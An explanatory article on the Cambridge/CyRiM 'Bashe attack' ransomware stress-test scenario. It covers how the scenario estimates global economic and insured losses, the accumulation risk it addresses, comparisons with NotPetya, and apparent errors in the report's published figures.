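# The Lloyd's "Bashe attack" malware scenario and its use in estimating correlated losses from AI

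## What the Bashe scenario is and the problem it was built for

"Bashe attack" is a fictional worldwide ransomware outbreak that University of Cambridge researchers devised for the insurance industry. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. CyRiM's *Bashe attack* (2019) estimates that the outbreak would cost the world economy between $85 billion and $193 billion across three versions of the scenario, and that insurers would pay $10 billion to $27 billion of that.

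Those totals made the news, but other people can also reuse the procedure behind them. At the back of the report, the Cambridge team printed instructions that let an insurer work out what this one event would cost across its own list of policies. Insurers need this kind of calculation wherever many customers depend on the same thing. Many organisations now build on AI models from a handful of providers, so one fault in one model could hurt many of them in the same week, and an insurer would need to do much the same calculation to estimate its losses.

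### Who made it and what for

The Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, part of the university's business school, wrote and modelled the scenario with the Cyber Risk Management project (CyRiM), which Nanyang Technological University in Singapore leads. Five companies fund CyRiM: the broker Aon (through its innovation centre), the London insurance market Lloyd's, the insurer MSIG, and the reinsurers SCOR and TransRe, which insure other insurers. They sit on its oversight board with Singapore's financial regulator and cyber security agency. The report came out on 29 January 2019, and Hussain and Nadkar covered it for Reuters that day.

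The funders sell cyber insurance, and CyRiM's stated aims include growing the market for it in Singapore. This interest is relevant to the report's discussion of "insurance opportunities", but it is unclear whether it would favor higher or lower loss estimates. A frightening total might persuade companies to buy cover or insurers to stop offering it.

The Cambridge team describes the scenario as a stress test, which assumes a bad event and works out the consequences, and adds, "It is not a prediction." CyRiM calls all three versions highly unlikely and gives none of them a return period, the average number of years between events of at least a given size. Catastrophe insurers normally want a return period. A common yardstick is 100 years, meaning a 1% chance in any given year, as used in Verisk's *Global insured catastrophe losses now expected to average $171 billion annually*. CyRiM does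 place its most severe version at "the 95th percentile of confidence", but that describes how pessimistic the assumptions are if an attack happens, not how often to expect one.

The Cambridge team proposed eleven scenarios and cut them to six, which insurance and technology experts then discussed at a workshop in Singapore. The six were the malware outbreak, fires in oil refineries, a flash crash on Asia-Pacific stock exchanges, an attack on a "smart nation" and its utilities, a mass theft of data from mobile phones, and an attack on the software that runs ports. The workshop and CyRiM's advisory board picked the malware outbreak and the ports attack for full loss estimates. They did not pick the malware outbreak for being the most likely disaster, and CyRiM published no ranking of the six by probability.

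### Accumulation risk

The problem that the scenario addresses is accumulation risk: the danger that one event causes losses on many insurance policies at once. (Bateman, in a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls it "aggregation".)

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim, and the claims are independent. The insurer should expect about 10 claims a year, give or take 3, and will get more than 20 in fewer than two years out of a thousand. So an insurer with $20 million available, half of it from that year's premiums, can almost always cover its claims.

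Suppose the 1,000 policies each still have a 1% chance of a claim per year, but a single 1-in-100-year event causes every claim. On average, 99 years out of 100 have no claims and the remaining year has 1,000. The average is still 10 claims a year, so an insurer that looks only at the average would charge the same premium. But the bad year costs $1 billion and is as likely to be the third year in business as the hundredth, so the insurer needs close to $1 billion of capital available.

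An insurer can't fix this by growing. If claims are independent, an insurer that expands from 1,000 policies to 10,000 expects 100 claims, give or take 10, so its results become steadier relative to its size. But if one event causes all the claims, selling ten times as many policies makes the insurer's loss from that event ten times as large.

Real portfolios lie somewhere between the two cases. For n policies that each have a probability p of a claim, and a correlation ρ between any two of them (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always claim together), the typical spread around the average is:

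standard deviation = √( n · p · (1 − p) · [1 + (n − 1) · ρ] )

With n = 1,000 and p = 0.01, this gives about 3 claims when ρ is 0 and about 100 when ρ is 1. A correlation of 0.01 gives about 10, more than triple the figure when ρ is 0. A correlation that weak would be very hard to detect in a few years of claims data, but it would still change how much capital the insurer ought to hold.

Insurers must hold capital against unexpected claims, so the mere possibility of a huge combined loss from accumulation restricts how much cyber risk they will take on (Pain 2023, *Cyber Risk Accumulation*). A property insurer can protect itself from hurricanes by selling policies on several coasts, but spreading policies geographically works much less well for cyber risk, because companies on every continent run the same software. In the Lloyd's press release for the scenario, *Global ransomware attack could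 cost businesses almost $200bn, new study finds*, Elizabeth Geary, then head of cyber at TransRe, said, "Malware respects no boundaries, whether geographic, industrial or legal."

### Why past claims could not answer the question

Insurers usually price a risk from their past losses, but in 2019 they had very little loss history for cyber insurance. CyRiM estimated that year's cyber premiums at $6.4 billion worldwide, compared with more than $2 trillion for all property and casualty insurance. The number of insurers selling cyber cover had grown from fewer than 50 in 2015 to more than 150 in 2018.

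Insurers entered the market because it looked profitable. From 2013 to 2018 they paid out only about half of their cyber premiums in claims. But the second insurer in the example above also looks profitable until the year that ruins it. A portfolio exposed to a 1-in-100-year event has an 82% chance of going 20 years without one, so even two decades without such a loss would have been little evidence that insurers were safe. CyRiM could find no cyber attack that had caused major claims from large numbers of policyholders. *Looking Beyond the Clouds* (2019), published later that year by the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter and the modelling firm CyberCube, reached the same view and named two 2017 attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, as the ones that had come closest.

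In *Could NotPetya's Tail Be Growing?* (2019), PCS, a firm that estimates losses for the insurance industry, lists twelve attacks between 1999 and 2017 that each did at least $500 million of economic damage. The largest, Mydoom in 2004, cost $38 billion. PCS found that few companies had cyber insurance when the attacks before WannaCry and NotPetya struck, which is a big part of why only those two cost insurers a meaningful amount. Many more companies are insured now, so past claims understate what a similar attack would cost insurers.

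Insurers still have little historical data on large cyber losses. Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* projects $16.4 billion in cyber premiums for 2026, more than double the 2019 figure. Yet the closest thing to a real test since NotPetya was an accident in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. CyberCube put the insured loss at $400 million to $1.5 billion, below the extreme scenarios that insurers model, according to (Re)in Asia's *CyberCube estimates CrowdStrike cyber insurance losses at between US$400m and US$1.5bn* (2024). *Cyber insurance unpacked* (Currat, Perry and Yong, 2026), a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, still lists limited historical data among the main obstacles to pricing and reports that insurers rely on scenario analysis instead.

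### The two precedents

WannaCry spread in May 2017 and infected more than 300,000 devices in 150 countries. It disrupted a third of the hospital trusts in England and cost the health service about £92 million. CyRiM uses an estimate of $8 billion for the worldwide damage, while PCS uses $4 billion. Insurers paid only $50 million to $60 million of it.

NotPetya followed in June. Bateman recounts that the Russian government launched the attack, which destroyed data at hundreds of organisations in dozens of countries. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers in ten days and lost up to $300 million. The attack cost about $10 billion in total, of which insurers bore more than $3 billion.

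Insurers covered under 2% of the damage from WannaCry and around 30% of the damage from NotPetya. PCS says this is largely because NotPetya hit bigger companies, whose property insurance also covered lost income. An estimate of economic damage is therefore a poor guide to insurance claims until someone works out which companies were hit and what policies they held. The Bashe model treats this as a separate step.

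Most of the insured loss from NotPetya fell on policies that were not written to cover cyber attacks. Affirmative cover explicitly insures against cyber losses, either as a separate policy or as an addition to another one. Non-affirmative cover, also called "silent cyber", is an older policy, typically on property, that may have to pay for a cyber loss because it does not clearly exclude it. Silent cover accounted for roughly 90% of the insured loss in the PCS figures reported by Evans (2018) in *Petya cyber industry loss passes $3bn driven by Merck & silent cyber*, and for about 85% in PCS's own account the following July. The drug company Merck alone accounted for around $2 billion of claims, of which $1.75 billion fell on silent cover and $250 million on its cyber policy, according to the trade publication Artemis.

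This makes NotPetya a poor guide to accumulation in two ways. An insurer that studied only its cyber policies would have missed most of the loss. And two companies' enormous claims made up more than 80% of the insured total, whereas the Bashe scenario involves a very large number of ordinary claims. Even the size of the enormous claims was unclear. CyRiM's report, published nearly three months after Evans's article, still put Merck's potential silent loss at $640 million, a little over a third of the figure PCS was already using.

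### What happens in the scenario

In the scenario, a criminal organisation in southeast Asia emails ransomware to companies just before New Year. Once one employee opens the message, the ransomware spreads across the company's network and by email to its contacts. Within 24 hours it has encrypted the data on nearly 30 million devices, about a hundred times as many as WannaCry infected. Governments tell everyone to disconnect, but most of the warnings come too late.

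The criminals demand $700 per device. Cleaning a device up costs about $350, so a company with good backups would pay the ransom only to recover faster. With 100 infected devices, paying costs $35,000 more than cleaning up, which is worth it only if the slower recovery would lose the company more than that in income. Small companies pay most often in the scenario, since they have less money and fewer staff for a clean-up. The largest companies pay least often, partly to protect their reputations. About 8% of healthcare companies pay to keep life-saving equipment running.

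WannaCry and NotPetya both had weaknesses that limited the damage. An outsider halted WannaCry by registering a web address for $10.69. WannaCry's makers also could not tell which victims had paid, so paying was pointless and they collected less than $150,000. Both attacks relied on software flaws that already had fixes, so up-to-date machines were much safer. The Cambridge team designed the Bashe attack without these weaknesses, so it has no kill switch, paying the ransom works, and prompt updating does not protect a company.

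These choices affect the modelled losses. Because paying the ransom works in the scenario, companies have a reason to pay, and some will claim the ransom from their insurers. CyRiM acknowledges that in real attacks, paying often fails to bring the files back. Because updating software doesn't help, the attack harms well-run companies as well as careless ones, which makes choosing customers carefully, an insurer's usual way to limit losses, less effective. A competent attacker could plausibly avoid any one of the weaknesses, but the likelihood of one attacker avoiding all of them at once is harder to judge, and CyRiM doesn't try to estimate it.

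### From a company's loss to an insurer's payment

The rest of the calculation uses two kinds of lost income. Business interruption is income a company loses because its own operations stop or slow, as when ransomware locks a shop's tills. Contingent business interruption is income it loses because a supplier or service provider has failed, even if its own machines still work.

A policy rarely pays the whole of either. The deductible is the first part of a loss, which the policyholder bears, and the limit is the most that the policy will pay. In the simplest form:

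payment = the smaller of (loss − deductible) and the limit, or nothing if the loss is below the deductible

Under a policy with a $500,000 deductible and a $10 million limit, the insurer pays nothing for a $300,000 loss, $2.5 million for a $3 million loss, and $10 million for a $20 million loss. In the last case, the company bears the other $10 million.

Low limits were the insurers' main protection in 2019. CyRiM estimated that half of all cyber policies had limits below $1 million and fewer than one in ten had limits above $10 million. But a limit only caps the loss on one policy, not the number of policies that pay out in the same week. A thousand policies with $1 million limits can still produce $1 billion in claims, so an insurer also needs to estimate how many of its customers one event would reach.

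## Estimating the economic loss from one malware event

CyRiM estimated the attack's cost to the whole economy before considering insurance. It used a dataset of companies grouped by industry, size and region. For each group, it estimated how many companies the malware would enter, how far it would spread inside them and how much income they would lose. It then added the losses of other companies that depend on the victims.

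The dataset covers countries that produce 92% of the world's GDP. It leaves out public bodies and companies with fewer than 20 employees, so it would not include England's health service, probably WannaCry's best-known victim.

The attack has three versions. In S1, CyRiM's best estimate, the ransomware works on one operating system. In S2, it works on two. In X1, it works on the same two, but the criminals send more emails, employees are more likely to fall for them, and the malware also deletes the victims' backups.

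### How the calculation works

The attack surface is the share of the world's devices that the malware can infect. "Operating System A" runs on 43.1% of devices and "Operating System B" on 54.2%, so the attack surface is 43.1% in S1 and 97.3% in S2 and X1. CyRiM roughly doubles the infection rates between S1 and S2 because of this difference. The rates therefore already account for the attack surface, and there is no need to multiply by it again.

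The infection rate is the share of companies that the malware enters. It depends on a company's size and on its industry's sectoral vulnerability score, which runs from 1 (most secure) to 5 (least secure). The score is based on how often and how badly malware has hit the industry and how good its defences are now. Banking, retail and education score 5, while pharmaceuticals and mining score 1. In S1, the malware enters 9% of the largest education companies but only 1% of medium-sized mining companies. Those rates rise to 16% and 2% in S2, and to 21% and 3% in X1.

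"Premier" companies, those with more than 2,000 employees and $3 billion in revenue, tend to have high infection rates because so many people could open the email. Small companies, with 20 to 100 employees, also have high rates because they spend little on security.

CyRiM derived the rates from its own dataset of malware outbreaks between 1988 and 2018 and from interviews with experts. It did not publish the dataset or the method it used to calculate the rates, so readers can't tell how much a figure like 9% is based on past outbreaks rather than judgement.

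The S2 rates also probably contain a misprint, as the columns for large and small companies seem to be swapped. As printed, the malware enters 13% of large retailers in S2 but only 11% in the more severe X1. Swapping the two headings makes S2 consistent with the other versions.

The replication rate is the share of a company's devices that the malware infects once it gets inside. CyRiM sorts victims into five bands by this rate, and industries with worse vulnerability scores have more companies in the upper bands. The top band is "40%+" because research and expert advice suggested that worms rarely spread much further inside a network. The bands are the same in all three versions.

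Each band has its own schedule of lost revenue, which shrinks over 30 days as the company recovers. In the top band, a company loses 50% of its revenue for five days, 45% for the next five, and then 23%, 11%, 6% and 3%. Multiplying each percentage by five days and adding them up gives 6.9 days of revenue. The same sum for every band gives the last column here:

| Devices infected | Share of victims, score 1 | Share of victims, score 5 | Revenue lost in first 5 days | Total days of revenue lost |
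|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 35% | 15% | 5% | 0.5 |
| 10–20% | 45% | 33% | 15% | 1.65 |
| 20–30% | 10% | 10% | 25% | 2.95 |
| 30–40% | 7% | 27% | 35% | 4.5 |
| 40%+ | 3% | 15% | 50% | 6.9 |

On average, a victim loses about 1.7 days of revenue in the most secure industries and 3.2 days in the least secure. (These averages are approximate for the global estimate, because CyRiM also used an unpublished score for how much each industry depends on connected systems.)

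The vulnerability score therefore affects the estimate twice, once through infection and once through replication. A large retailer in S1 has a 6% chance of infection and would lose 3.2 days of revenue if infected, for an expected loss of 0.19 days. A large energy company, with a score of 2, has a 2% chance and would lose 2.1 days, for an expected loss of 0.04 days. The retailer's expected loss is more than four times as large relative to its revenue, so a mistake in an industry's score can greatly change its estimated loss.

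The contagion multiplier accounts for companies that are not infected but lose income because a supplier or customer is disrupted. It is the ratio of an industry's indirect loss to its direct loss. With a multiplier of 0.5, a direct loss of $10 million leads to $5 million of indirect loss. CyRiM estimated the multipliers from the World Input-Output Database, which records how much each industry buys from every other industry across countries. Banking and finance have a multiplier of about 1.

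The last costs are cleaning up devices, at $350 each, and paying ransoms, at $700 each. In S1 they come to about $8 billion and $1.1 billion, which implies roughly 23 million cleaned devices and 1.6 million ransomed ones. That is a little below the "nearly 30 million" in the story, but close enough to suggest that the two parts of the report are consistent.

For each group of companies, the whole calculation amounts to roughly this:

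direct loss per victim = daily revenue × days of revenue lost + clean-up and ransom costs

economic loss = number of companies × infection rate × direct loss per victim × (1 + contagion multiplier)

Adding up the groups gives the global total.

### The results

| | S1 | S2 | X1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected companies | 250,000 | 501,000 | 613,000 |
| Lost productivity and consumption ($bn) | 50 | 93 | 112 |
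| Clean-up ($bn) | 8 | 15 | 18 |
| Ransoms ($bn) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Direct loss ($bn)** | 59 | 110 | 133 |
| **Indirect loss ($bn)** | 26 | 49 | 60 |
| **Total loss ($bn)** | 85 | 159 | 193 |
| United States ($bn) | 46 | 77 | 89 |
| Europe ($bn) | 30 | 61 | 76 |
| Asia ($bn) | 6 | 14 | 19 |
| Rest of world ($bn) | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| Indirect loss ÷ direct loss | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Total loss per infected company | $340,000 | $317,000 | $315,000 |

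*Some components do not add up exactly because of rounding.*

Europe has the most infected companies in every version, but the US loses the most money because it has more premier companies. In the model, a premier company earns more than 1,500 times as much per day as a small one. Suppose the malware infects 10 premier and 1,000 small companies in one region, and 5 premier and 5,000 small companies in another. If a small company earns 1 unit a day and a premier company earns 1,500, the victims in the first region earn 16,000 units a day. Those in the second earn 12,500, even though there are about five times as many of them.

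For the same reason, few victims in S1 would lose close to the average of $340,000. A small manufacturer with $6 million in annual revenue would lose about $46,000, while a premier one with 1,500 times the revenue would lose about $69 million.

Retail has the largest loss in S1, at $15 billion, followed by healthcare at $10 billion and manufacturing at $9 billion. This is partly because CyRiM counts wholesalers and car dealers as retail. In X1 the three losses are almost equal, at $25 billion, $25 billion and $24 billion. Asia loses less than the US or Europe partly because fewer of its companies are in high-scoring industries.

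### Why the loss rises in step with the number of victims

From S1 to S2, the number of infected companies doubles and the total loss rises by 87%, so the loss per victim falls slightly. The ratio of indirect to direct loss barely changes. Total loss in the model is therefore roughly proportional to the number of infected companies. The industry figures show a similar pattern. In manufacturing, the infection rate for premier companies rises from 5% in S1 to 14% in X1, a factor of 2.8, and the industry's loss rises by a factor of 2.7.

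The small fall in loss per victim probably comes from a change in who the victims are. The US, with its many premier companies, accounts for 54% of the loss in S1 and 46% in X1.

It's surprising that X1 doesn't have a higher loss per victim than S2, since in X1 the malware destroys backups. But the economic estimate has no separate cost for lost data, and companies recover on the same 30-day schedule whether or not their backups survive. The entire increase from S2 to X1 comes from having more victims. (Even this doesn't quite reconcile. Infection rates rise by about 35% in most industries between S2 and X1, but the number of infected companies rises by only 22%. A smaller increase in retail explains some of the gap.)

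A linear model has no tipping point, or level of infection beyond which the damage suddenly gets much worse. The scenario's narrative includes several possible tipping points: banks become wary of lending to each other, a broker-dealer can't meet its obligations, and so many companies want new computers and technicians at once that repairs slow down. But in the calculation, a company takes just as long to recover when 613,000 companies need help as when 250,000 do.

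This omission could make the estimate much too low. If the queue for repairs in X1 made every company lose 50% more revenue, lost productivity and consumption would rise from $112 billion to $168 billion. With the same contagion multiplier, the total would be about $274 billion instead of $193 billion, still excluding losses from a financial panic.

The spread of the malware between companies is also missing from the calculation. In the story, each victim emails the malware to its contacts, but in the model the infection rate is simply an input. Hillairet, Lopez and Sopgoui (2026), in *A stochastic SIR model for cyber contagion*, instead adapt a standard model of epidemics. It divides companies into susceptible (S), infected (I) and removed (R), where "removed" means recovered or secured. In its simplest form:

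new infections per day = β × S × I ÷ N

Here N is the total number of companies and β is the rate at which an infected company passes the malware on. This kind of model does have a tipping point. Suppose 100 of a million companies start off infected. If each victim would infect 0.9 others on average when everyone else is susceptible, the outbreak dies out after about 1,000 infections, but if each would infect 1.1 others, it reaches roughly 180,000. A small change in how contagious the malware is can therefore change the loss greatly, whereas a 20% error in a Bashe infection rate produces only a 20% error in the loss.

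Hillairet and colleagues let the contagion rate vary at random and allowed malware to pass between subsidiaries of the same company. They fitted their model to the LockBit ransomware attacks of May to July 2024 and applied it to 2,929 companies around Paris. Their approach needs more hard-to-check assumptions about how companies infect each other, so it isn't obviously more accurate than the Bashe calculation. But it can represent an outbreak that starts to spread rapidly, which the Bashe calculation can't.

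### Checking the numbers against NotPetya

CyRiM compares its totals with the $10 billion that NotPetya cost. They are about 8 times as large in S1, 16 times in S2 and 19 times in X1. But the losses are distributed very differently. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) identifies eight large public companies that NotPetya hit directly. They lost about $1.8 billion in total, an average of $227 million each, compared with $340,000 for the average victim in S1.

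Losses at individual companies are a better test. The consumer goods company Reckitt Benckiser lost $117 million to NotPetya, which Crosignani and colleagues put at 1% of its annual sales, or 3.7 days' worth. The Bashe schedule gives an average of 2.8 days for an infected manufacturer, and 4.5 days for one with 30–40% of its devices infected. So the schedule looks reasonable for this company, although companies that NotPetya barely affected had less reason to publish their losses.

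The experience of two other victims suggests errors in opposite directions. Customers of FedEx's European subsidiary still faced delays six weeks after the attack, but the Bashe schedule stops at 30 days. The skincare company Beiersdorf said that €35 million of its second-quarter sales had moved to the third quarter. CyRiM counts lost revenue for each day of disruption, so it would overstate the cost wherever customers buy later instead. Lost revenue also exceeds lost profit, because a company that sells less usually spends less on materials.

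The contagion multiplier matches the evidence least well. Crosignani and colleagues conservatively estimate that the customers of the eight companies lost $7.3 billion in profits, four times what the companies lost. In the Bashe scenario, indirect losses are less than half of direct losses. A ratio of four would raise the indirect loss in S1 from $26 billion to $236 billion.

That would probably be too high, because NotPetya's eight victims included very large shipping and delivery companies that many customers relied on, while most of the 250,000 victims in S1 are far smaller. Crosignani and colleagues also found no significant losses among the victims' suppliers or the customers' own customers. But they found that customers with few alternative suppliers suffered most. In a Bashe attack, many of the alternatives would be down too, so the multiplier should rise with the size of the attack.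 Holding it constant probably makes the severe versions look too mild relative to S1.

### Severity without a probability

X1's "95th percentile" label probably means that, if an attack of this kind happened, about 95% of the credible combinations of assumptions would give a smaller loss. CyRiM says X1 is not an upper bound. CyRiM doesn't publish a distribution of losses that would let readers check the percentile, so the label looks more like a judgement than a statistical result.

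Even a well-founded percentile wouldn't provide a return period, because that also depends on how often such attacks happen:

chance of a loss above $193 billion in a year = chance of an attack in that year × 5%

A loss above $193 billion would have a return period of 200 years if the chance of an attack were 10% a year, and 2,000 years if it were 1%. CyRiM doesn't estimate the chance of an attack, so its report is compatible with both. An insurer can use the scenario to check whether it would survive such an attack, but not to price the risk.

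Other scenarios include more information about uncertainty. Lloyd's (2017) gave an average loss of $53 billion for an extreme disruption of cloud services, with a range from $15 billion to $121 billion depending on factors such as how long the disruption lasts. Hillairet and colleagues calculate the probability that losses exceed any chosen amount during an outbreak. This is also not an annual probability, which would require an estimate of how often outbreaks happen.

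Lloyd's did attach return periods to a later scenario, an attack on a major financial payments system. Estimated five-year losses range from $2.2 trillion for a 1-in-30-year event to $16 trillion for a 1-in-1,000-year event, according to Insurance Day's *Systemic cyber event could cause global losses of $16trn*.

Leaving out the return period at least avoids false precision, since it's unclear how reliable such figures are. Pain reports that three commercial modelling firms, using the same artificial set of policies, estimated the insured loss from a 1-in-50-year cyber event at $24 billion, $10 billion and $6 billion. The firms' estimates have become more similar, but Simon Heather of the broker Gallagher Re, who contributed to Pain's report, warns that this is partly because they adjust their models to match insurers' opinions.

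### Criticism of the inputs

Pain cites the $193 billion figure and criticises single-scenario estimates in general, mainly because it's hard to establish whether their losses are credible. Small changes in the assumptions about permanent damage, the length of the outage and the time to recover can change the total a great deal, and even experts struggle to judge those assumptions. He also notes that early cyber models relied almost entirely on "expert judgement, conjecture and speculation" because there was so little data.

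Some evidence suggests that industry scenarios overestimate losses. In *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risk Scenarios*, Eling, Elvedi and Falco (2023) used a single model of how disruption spreads between industries to estimate losses from six widely discussed scenarios. Their estimates ranged from $0.7 billion to $35 billion, so even the S1 loss is more than twice their highest figure. This doesn't show that the Bashe total is wrong, since the Bashe attack could be worse than those six. The American Academy of Actuaries' article about the same work, *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks*, includes a warning that the uncertainty is significant.

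CyRiM defends the scenario as a stress test that companies can use to challenge their assumptions and compare their preparations. Shaun Wang, who led the project, argued in the Lloyd's press release that applying expert knowledge is a sound way to estimate losses when data are lacking. This is a good answer for an insurer that wants to know whether it could survive a severe attack, because the inputs only have to be plausible for that purpose.

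CyRiM also says it based the scenario on historical events, as modellers do for natural catastrophes. This comparison is weaker, because hurricane modellers can test their estimates against many destructive storms but, as Pain points out, nobody can validate a cyber catastrophe model without a catastrophe to compare it with.

Outsiders could judge the Bashe report's inputs more easily if it disclosed more of them. The report does give some infection rates, so an insurer that thinks 6% is too high for large retailers can use 3% instead, which halves that part of the loss. The insurer can't easily adjust the contagion multipliers, because CyRiM doesn't list them. Munich Re, Gallagher Re and Beazley later spent a year building another model of malware losses, and describe its outputs as fully transparent.

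## Turning the event into claims on an insurance portfolio

The Bashe report's appendix explains how insurers can turn the infection rates and revenue losses into claims on a particular set of policies. CyRiM describes the procedure as consistent with its estimate for the whole industry.

### The procedure

Most of the money that insurers pay out in the scenario is for business interruption. To estimate those claims, an insurer would:

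1. Select the cyber policies that cover business interruption, and sort them by industry and company size.
2. Divide each industry's policies among the five replication bands, using the industry's vulnerability score.
3. Multiply each policyholder's daily revenue by the days of revenue lost in its band, and then by its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of what it sells. (Insurance replaces lost profit, not lost sales.)
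4. Subtract the deductible and cap the result at the limit.
5. Multiply by the infection rate for that industry, company size and version of the attack.
6. Multiply by 67%, the share of these claims that CyRiM assigns to affirmative cyber cover.

The insurer then does the same for its traditional property policies, with 33% in the last step.

An insurer has to subtract the deductible from the loss at each infected company before multiplying by the infection rate. If the average infected company loses $1.3 million and 6% of companies are infected, the average loss across all companies is $78,000. An insurer that subtracted a $500,000 deductible from that average would wrongly conclude that it owed nothing.

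### A worked example

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 large retailers. Each has revenue of $1 million a day, a 40% gross margin, a $10 million limit and a $500,000 deductible. These figures are illustrative assumptions, though the deductible matches CyRiM's own assumption of 5% of the limit. With retail's vulnerability score of 5, the infected retailers divide up like this:

| Devices infected | Share of infected retailers | Days of revenue lost | Lost margin ($m) | Payout ($m) |
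|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 15% | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 10–20% | 33% | 1.65 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| 20–30% | 10% | 2.95 | 1.18 | 0.68 |
| 30–40% | 27% | 4.5 | 1.80 | 1.30 |
| 40%+ | 15% | 6.9 | 2.76 | 2.26 |

Weighting the payouts by the shares gives an average of $0.81 million per infected retailer. In S1, the malware enters 6% of large retailers, so the expected claims on the cyber policies are:

1,000 × 6% × 67% × $0.81 million ≈ $33 million

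In X1, the infection rate is 11% and the total is about $60 million.

The limit has no effect here, since even a retailer in the worst band loses far less than $10 million. But the deductible leaves the retailers to bear 36% of their lost margin.

The 67% is questionable for this portfolio. The 67% and 33% together imply that every infected policyholder claims on either a cyber policy or a property policy. But all 1,000 of these retailers have cyber policies, and it's hard to see why a third of the infected ones would claim on something else. If every infected retailer claimed on its cyber policy, the S1 total would be $49 million.

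Other types of cover add to the claims. An infected company spends $350 per computer on investigation and clean-up, except for computers it recovers by paying the ransom. At CyRiM's average of 3,750 devices for a large company, that comes to $1.3 million, slightly more than the average lost margin. If a separate $500,000 deductible applied, these costs would add about $48 million of claims in S1.

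Ransoms add almost nothing to the claims. On average, the malware infects 20% of a company's devices, and the company pays the ransom on 4% of those. That comes to $21,000 for 30 devices, which is well below the deductible.

### What the average rates hide

This calculation accounts for correlation only by assuming that a single attack exposes all the policies at once. The insurer then multiplies by average rates, as though exactly 60 of its 1,000 retailers would be infected.

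If infections were independent once the attack had started, this would be a reasonable shortcut, because the number of infected retailers would usually be between about 45 and 75. But suppose 300 of the retailers use the same email filter, which has a 20% chance of letting the malware through to all of them, and the other 700 are safe. The expected number of infections is still 60, and the procedure still gives $33 million. The actual outcome would be an 80% chance of no claims and a 20% chance of $163 million in claims.

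An insurer can't determine this from its policyholders' industry and size alone. It would also need to know which products and contractors they share, and the procedure has no step for collecting that information.

### The industry totals

For the industry estimate, CyRiM assumed that 70% of cyber insurance is in the United States, 20% in Europe, 8% in Asia and 2% elsewhere. Policy limits range from $500,000 to $200 million. About 9% of infected companies have cover and make a claim.

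| Insured loss ($bn) | S1 | S2 | X1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business interruption, affirmative | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.7 |
| Business interruption, non-affirmative | 2.4 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| Incident response | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| Ransoms | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Data and software | – | – | 2.5 |
| Contingent business interruption | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Liability, excluding technology suppliers | 1.1 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
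| Liability of technology suppliers | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| **Total** | **10.2** | **14.5** | **27.3** |
| Share of economic loss | 12% | 9% | 14% |
| Infected companies that claim | 21,000 | 43,000 | 53,000 |

Business interruption makes up 71% of the total in S1 and 59% in X1, where lost data and lawsuits cost more. Insurers pay 9% to 14% of the economic loss, compared with around 30% for NotPetya. CyRiM takes this as evidence of widespread underinsurance.

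The claims are 1.2 to 3.4 times the $6.4 billion of annual cyber premiums. These ratios leave out non-affirmative business interruption, since other premiums pay for that cover. Including it would raise the ratios to between 1.6 and 4.3. An insurer that sells both cyber and property policies should look at the combined figure, because it pays both sets of claims from the same capital.

### Why contingent claims are so small

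Indirect losses in the scenario are $26 billion to $60 billion. Contingent business interruption claims are only $0.2 billion to $0.3 billion, less than 1% of the indirect losses. CyRiM says it would have expected much larger claims and attributes the gap to the small number of companies with this cover.

The portfolio procedure supports that explanation. It has 45% of the companies that escape infection still suffering a supply-chain outage. For example, some lose 45% of their revenue for two and a half days, and others lose 32% for seven and a half days. If all 1,000 retailers in the example had contingent cover on the same terms, they would claim about $37 million in S1, more than the $33 million for direct business interruption.

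Even the $37 million may be too low, because the procedure seems to count the 45% twice. The shares of companies in the table of outages add up to only 46%, so the other 54% already have no outage, but the insurer then has to multiply by 45%. Without that multiplication, the retailers would claim $83 million.

All three versions of the attack also share one table of outages. Because the insurer applies it only to uninfected companies, contingent claims in the example are slightly lower in X1 than in S1. They should be higher, since more suppliers are down in X1.

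Policy wording probably explains some of the gap too. According to *Cyber Realistic Disaster Scenario Development and Modelling* (Georgiou, 2024), contingent cover in a cyber policy typically applies when an outsourced service provider under written contract fails, and the policy may require the provider to be a direct supplier. A retailer whose stock is stuck in an infected port may therefore have no claim.

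Take-up of contingent business interruption cover was low in 2019, but insurers shouldn't assume it still is. Georgiou lists this cover among the common parts of a cyber policy. In the Bashe estimate, insurers pay about 14% of direct lost productivity and consumption in both S1 and X1. If they paid the same share of indirect losses, contingent claims would be about $3.7 billion in S1 and $8.6 billion in X1.

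### Errors in the published figures

Several of the report's numbers don't fit together, and CyRiM doesn't explain why. Some of the errors would change an insurer's result.

The large and small columns in the S2 infection table appear to be swapped. At the printed rate of 13%, the retailer portfolio has $71 million of claims in S2, more than the $60 million in X1. At 10%, the rate in the other column, it has $54 million. An annex also prints the X1 rates with these two headings reversed, which would make the X1 rate for large retailers 15% instead of 11%. The report's text supports the lower figure in both cases, since CyRiM says that premier and small companies have the highest infection rates.

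The technology liability figures also look wrong at first. CyRiM assumes 30 lawsuits in X1 with an expected loss of $3 million each, which makes $90 million, not $1.3 billion. But $3 million is also the appendix's figure for a small technology supplier, and the figure for a premier one is $48 million. Three, six and thirty lawsuits at $48 million come to $0.14 billion, $0.29 billion and $1.44 billion, close to the published $0.1 billion, $0.3 billion and $1.3 billion. So the totals probably assume that nearly all the defendants are very large companies, and the $3 million in the text is a mistake. (Either way, CyRiM calls its liability assumptions "highly speculative".)

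The published data and software losses are harder to reconcile with the appendix, which allows $500 for each of five key computers, or $2,500 per company. Even if all 613,000 infected companies in X1 were insured and had no deductible, the total would be $1.5 billion, but the published loss is $2.5 billion. Counting only the 53,000 companies that claim, it would be $0.13 billion. An insurer that follows the appendix will therefore estimate almost no loss for a type of cover that makes up 9% of the industry total.

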